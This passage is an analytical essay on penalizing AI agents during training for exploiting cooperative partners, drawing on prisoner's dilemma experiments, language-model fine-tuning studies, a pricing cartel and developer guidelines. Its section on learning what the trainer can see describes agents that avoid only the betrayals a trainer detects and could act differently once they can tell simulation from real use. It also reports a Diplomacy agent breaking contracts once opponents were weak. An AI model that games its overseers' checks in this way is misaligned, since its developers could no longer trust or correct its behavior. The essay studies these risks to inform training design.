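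*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studied 16 agents playing the prisoner's dilemma for 30,000 episodes. In each episode, every agent saw the others' last moves, picked a partner and played one round. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, so defecting on a cooperator earned 1 point more than cooperating with one.

There were nine types of agent, each with its own reward. Selfish agents simply collected points. Utilitarian agents received the sum of both players' points, and equality agents did best when both players earned the same. Some types were antisocial, such as one that earned a reward for every defection. The type that matters most here had this reward:

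- −ξ for defecting on a partner whose last move was to cooperate
- 0 for anything else

The researchers set ξ to 5. Each population contained eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

When the eight were penalized agents, they learned very early to cooperate almost all the time. Yet overall cooperation settled at about 60 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent in populations with eight utilitarians. The penalized agents had learned to pick aggressive partners, who repeatedly defected on them. They earned fewer points than any other type.

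They did this because an agent that plays only with defectors can't betray a cooperator. Five per cent of moves were random, so even an agent that had learned to cooperate would defect by accident about once in 40 rounds. It lost 5 points each time this happened with a cooperative partner, but none with a defector.

The agent also lost no reward when it was exploited, because the penalty was its whole reward and its points in the game didn't count. If its reward had been its points minus the penalty, it could have earned 3 by cooperating with a cooperator but at most 1 against a defector, so it would have had good reason to seek out cooperators. The experiment is therefore a warning against training an agent on a penalty alone. Tennant and colleagues leave combinations of moral and selfish rewards to future work.

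### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose we subtract c points whenever an agent defects on a cooperator, using the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from earlier. The agent's rewards are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 − c | 1 |

With a penalty c of 3, defecting on a cooperator is worth 2 and cooperating is worth 3. Any penalty above 2 makes cooperating with a cooperator the better choice. The penalty doesn't change the payoffs against a defector, so the agent can still defect on one.

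In the terms used earlier, the penalty removes greed but leaves fear. If both players move at once and the agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth (5 − c)p + (1 − p). Cooperating is better when p is above 1/(c − 1). This threshold is one half for a penalty of 3, a quarter for a penalty of 5 and a tenth for a penalty of 11. A very large penalty therefore makes the agent cooperate with partners who will probably betray it.

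Basing the penalty on the partner's previous move, as Tennant and colleagues did, avoids this problem. The agent already knows that move, and it incurs the penalty for defecting on a recent cooperator whatever the partner does next, so any penalty above 2 is enough. A partner can still cooperate once and then defect, but it loses its protection after one round.

### What carries over to language models

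The same group later fine-tuned language models with moral rewards in games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An and Du (2025) report in *MoralReason* that the trained model applied what it had learned to similar games, but they doubt how much this proves because the training was long and the test games closely resembled the training game.

An and Du tested whether moral training carries over outside games. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through 680 dilemmas on which people disagree, each with two possible actions, as a utilitarian, as a follower of duties and as a virtue ethicist. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to reason and choose in one of these ways. On dilemmas it hadn't seen, its alignment score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and by 0.450 for duties.

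The score measures how well the model's choices fit one framework compared with the others, not the share of answers that were correct. The new dilemmas came from the same collection as the old ones. The model also gained nothing by choosing badly, whereas an exploiter benefits from doing so.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, came closer to testing restraint. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. In the selfish version's examples, the player maximized its own payoff. In the moral version's examples, the player gave equal weight to that payoff and to what it would earn if the other side followed the same strategy.

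These are the shares of second movers who cooperated, averaged over six sets of payoffs:

| | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 6% |
| Original GPT-4o | 98% | 2% |
| Selfish version | 0% | 0% |
| Moral version | 89% | 6% |

The original model already spared cooperators and punished defectors, so moral training had little to add. More strikingly, 400 examples were enough to remove its restraint. In the Trust game, which was not in the training examples, the moral version returned money 88 per cent of the time and the selfish version 55 per cent, so the selfishness carried over only partly.

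Training on a general moral principle doesn't guarantee restraint in every game. The moral version made one exception, in a game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, where it cooperated with cooperators only 32 per cent of the time. Two players who each exploit the other when they move second earn 50 on average in that game, more than the 45 they get from mutual cooperation. A rule of exploiting cooperators therefore passes the test of asking what would happen if everybody followed it.

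### The case for a penalty

The argument for penalizing exploitation in training has four premises:

1. Exploitation harms the norm as well as the immediate victim.
2. The exploiter's reward leaves this harm out.
3. Nobody outside training will reliably make the exploiter pay for it.
4. A penalty in training changes what the agent does afterwards.

If all four are true, training has to supply the missing cost.

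The harm to the norm is real but very hard to measure. In the fishing example, the same violation did 79 times as much damage in one group as in the other, so no developer could base an exact penalty on this harm. The victim's loss is easier to measure and often justifies a penalty by itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the exploiter gains 2 points and its partner loses 3.

How long training lasts and who takes part determine whether the reward reflects the harm. The crew that set off the collapse of the closed season ended up losing too. If a learner stayed in one population long enough, its reward would fall in the same way, and it might learn from that. But most training games end long before a norm could collapse, and a deployed agent often deals with strangers it will never meet again.

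Outside sanctions work poorly on a finished model. A driver can honk at a self-driving car or refuse to let it in next time, but a car with a fixed policy won't learn from either. Courts and regulators can fine the company, which gives it a reason to change the training. Legal sanctions may well lead to a penalty in training rather than replace it.

The last premise has the weakest evidence. Penalties and moral examples clearly change behavior in the games used for training and in similar games, but we know much less about whether they still do so when an agent has a great deal to gain in an unfamiliar setting.

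The argument therefore supports penalizing an agent when it plainly harms someone who is holding back, but not trying to penalize the exploitation of every convention.

### Would penalized agents be easy prey?

An agent that won't exploit others may lose to agents that will. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine language models in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Some versions of the games were neutral, and others had moral stakes, such as whether to violate users' privacy to win customers from a rival. The other player either always cooperated or always defected.

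All nine models cooperated more when there were moral stakes, although their rates ranged from 7.9 to 76.3 per cent. GPT-4o's rate rose from 20.1 to 68.1 per cent, while its payoff score fell from 79.8 to 32.3. The researchers calculate this score by comparing each move with the most profitable one available, so a model that cooperates more must score lower.

The survival figures are better evidence that restraint can endanger the agent that shows it. In some games, a company that earned too little in any round went out of business. In rounds where this could happen, GPT-4o always earned enough in the neutral version, but only 53.9 per cent of the time when there were moral stakes.

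But Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned enough in 75.9 per cent of these rounds while still cooperating 55.8 per cent of the time. It matched its opponent's previous move in 76.1 per cent of rounds, compared with 57.9 per cent for GPT-4o. A model that ignored its opponent would match it about 50 per cent of the time. Claude's restraint depended more on what its opponent did, which probably helped it survive, though cooperating less must have helped too.

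Developers can answer this objection by penalizing only the betrayal of cooperators and leaving the agent's ordinary reward unchanged. The agent can then defend itself and has no reason to seek out bullies. It will still earn less than an exploiter, because restraint means giving up some profit.

### Weakness, error and bluffing

A partner who doesn't fight back may be following a norm, but may also be weak, confused or inattentive. GPT-OSS, for instance, gave up its coins partly because it failed to notice a false claim about rock, paper, scissors. If the trainer can't tell these cases apart, training will sometimes penalize fair play.

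Even a fairly accurate detector of exploitation could often penalize skill. Suppose that an agent wins 100 games, 10 by exploiting restraint and 90 by skill, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of the exploitative wins and 10 per cent of the skilled ones. It flags 9 wins of each kind, so half of the penalties are for skilled wins. An agent trained this way might become too cautious, like the self-driving cars that wait too long.

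In many settings, the reason for the victim's weakness doesn't matter. A self-driving car shouldn't force a cyclist off the road, whether the cyclist is polite, slow or distracted. A penalty for harm covers all three cases without requiring the trainer to guess the cyclist's motives. In a contest such as chess, where players are supposed to take advantage of mistakes, the trainer can leave the penalty out.

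Bluffing raises a similar difficulty, because some games and markets permit it. A poker bluff doesn't exploit anyone's restraint, but betraying an ally in Diplomacy does, even though the rules allow it. A developer could reasonably permit betrayal in the game and forbid the same tactic in a business deal.

A model trained to exploit cooperative conventions in one setting may start doing so in others. Ye and Steinhardt's agents misused a reporting system after training on unrelated harmful material. A developer who trains a model to win games by betrayal would be wise to state in the prompt that betrayal is allowed, and then test the model where it has no such permission.

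### Restraint that deserves to be broken

Some cooperation harms outsiders. In a price cartel, each firm refrains from undercutting the others, so their customers pay higher prices. A firm that lowers its price exploits the others' restraint in the sense used here.

Lu and colleagues' pricing experiment lets us work this out. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and firm i sells

100 × e^(8 − 4p_i) / (e^(8 − 4p_1) + e^(8 − 4p_2) + 1)

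units, where p_1 and p_2 are the two prices. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.93, while competing firms would charge about 1.47. The formula gives these results:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | Total units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.93 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 72.6 |
| First charges 1.65, second 1.93 | 41.3 | 19.3 | 84.3 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 94.3 |

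The first firm gains 7.6 by undercutting its partner. If training penalized its pricing agent by 8 for defecting on a cooperator, the agent would keep the price at 1.93, so the training would protect the cartel.

The remedy is to count everyone the action affects. By the usual measure of consumer benefit for this kind of demand, the price cut is worth about 14.0 to customers and costs the second firm 14.5, so the net harm to others is about 0.5. A penalty equal to that harm would be far too small to cancel the agent's gain of 7.6, so the agent would still cut its price.

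In the experiment, moral agents set lower prices than selfish ones or the original GPT-4o. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, all three charged more than the competitive price, but the moral agents charged the least. When the instructions pointed out that undercutting raises sales, pairs of moral agents often priced slightly below the competitive level.

The agents' moral principle doesn't explain the low prices, though they seem good for customers. Under the principle, a firm considers what it would earn if the other did the same, and two firms that charge the same price earn most at 1.93. Customers' interests don't count, so if anything the principle should have raised prices. There were only three runs for each pairing and prompt, and the low prices may be a side effect of the fine-tuning.

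### Learning what the trainer can see

An agent may learn to avoid only the betrayals that its trainer detects. If the trainer catches a quarter of them at random, the penalty has to be four times as large, or above 8 in the earlier example. If it catches 1 per cent, the penalty has to be above 200. With penalties that large, any false alarm would severely punish an agent that had betrayed no one.

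Raising the penalty doesn't help if the agent can tell which cases the trainer will catch, because it can cooperate in those and defect in the rest. Similarly, the Learned Deviator in Diplomacy kept nearly all its contracts until its opponents were too weak to retaliate.

Trainers can respond by checking at random and by training in simulations, where they can see every move and every player's private information. This helps only as long as the agent can't tell a simulation from real use, but the same problem affects any behavior that developers try to instil by reward. It is a reason to keep testing agents after training, but it does little to justify letting them exploit people openly.

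### What to penalize

A developer who decides on a penalty still has to choose what triggers it. The options differ in what they catch:

| Case | Broken promises | Harm above a baseline | Any profit from restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a peace contract in Diplomacy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cutting in front of a courteous driver | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sheltering among bystanders | No | Only if risk counts as harm | Yes |
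| Keeping tokens while others contribute | No, unless it promised them | Depends on the baseline | Yes |
| Undercutting a price cartel | Yes, if it agreed to the price | Little, if customers count | Yes |
| Bluffing in poker | No | Yes, since the opponent loses | No |

Broken promises are the easiest violations to detect. In Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy games, a program only had to check whether a move was on the contract's list of permitted moves. But a penalty for broken promises would miss the many conventions that involve no promise, and an agent could escape it by promising less, which would make the agent a less useful partner.

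The courtesy term for self-driving cars penalizes harm to others that exceeds a baseline. It protects people who have neither made nor received a promise, including those who can't retaliate. But it requires a model of what the other party wants, and the choice of baseline can determine the result.

A penalty on any profit from restraint follows the removal test directly. It could take the form

λ × max(0, L − max(0, L_free)),

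where L is the agent's lead over its partner and L_free is the lead it would have if the partner stopped holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, a successful betrayal gives L = 5 and L_free = 0. The penalty is then 5λ, which is above 2 when λ is above 0.4. In mutual cooperation, L is 0 and L_free is −5, because the agent would fall behind if its partner defected. The formula counts a negative L_free as 0, so the agent pays nothing.

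This version fits the definition best but is the least practical. It requires estimating what the partner would have done without the norm, which may be possible in a board game but is guesswork in street traffic. It would also penalize acceptable behavior. For example, a delivery robot on a marked crosswalk gets ahead of the cars only because they yield, but it takes no more than its turn.

For most purposes, penalizing harm above a baseline looks like the best starting point, provided that the measure includes risk and harm to outsiders. A separate penalty for broken promises can cover cases where harm is hard to measure. The removal test is probably more useful for checking a trained agent. Developers could let the simulated partners stop holding back, see how much of the agent's lead disappears, and decide whether the agent was entitled to that part.

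### Changing the opponents instead

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and train the agent among partners who retaliate. They then don't need to define exploitation, because it no longer earns the agent more reward than cooperation. In the earlier arithmetic, with a discount factor of 0.9, this required more than about 56 per cent of partners to retaliate.

In Tennant and colleagues' mixed populations, selfish agents learned to cooperate much less with kind partners than with partners that had a reason to retaliate. By the end, they cooperated in only about 10 per cent of rounds when most of the population was utilitarian, and in close to 40 per cent when most were equality agents. An equality agent gets its full reward whenever both players make the same move, so it has a reason to answer defection with defection.

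An agent trained this way learns to respect partners who can retaliate. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, for example, cooperated with one another but took more than their share from partners who always cooperated. Adding defenceless partners to training wouldn't fix this, since a selfish learner would discover that it can exploit them safely.

A penalty does the most good when the exploited party can't retaliate. It therefore makes sense to combine a penalty with training against partners that do retaliate, which teaches the agent when to cooperate and when to defend itself. No experiment described here has tested this combination.

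### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, including towards people they don't work for. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. Its courtesy to other AI agents is a form of conditional restraint, because Claude should be courteous to agents that are courteous in return and may treat them with suspicion if they turn out to be hostile.

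The rules on honesty are stricter and don't depend on how the other side behaves. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, although it may withhold information. An agent selling a used car could keep quiet about the lowest price it would accept, but it couldn't invent a rival bidder. One of Anthropic's reasons is that Claude talks to so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

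Anthropic defines deception as creating false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. Statements that both sides know to be a performance, such as lines in a role-play, don't count as lies. This seems to allow bluffing in poker. It is less clear whether it allows false promises in Diplomacy, where players accept that lies will occur but a false promise works only if somebody believes it.

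The constitution also covers harm to outsiders. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. Claude is supposed to weigh how likely and how severe a harm is and how many people it affects, which is close to penalizing the risk of harm as well as harm itself. It should also treat its answers as policies by imagining everyone who might send the same message. Reasoning about a convention this way would mean considering the damage that many copies of a model could do by breaking it.

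OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for caution about going further. It says that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A developer that decided which conventions deserve protection would face a similar problem, as the cartel shows. Rules against lying and harming outsiders require fewer such decisions.

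Anthropic's short list of absolute prohibitions covers things like weapons of mass destruction but not exploiting other people's restraint, so Claude has to use its judgment. Suppose a user asks it to manage their share of a common fund that everyone else pays into. Claude could withhold the user's contribution without lying or breaking a promise, and each of the others would lose only a little. Being considerate might mean contributing anyway, but that would spend the user's money.
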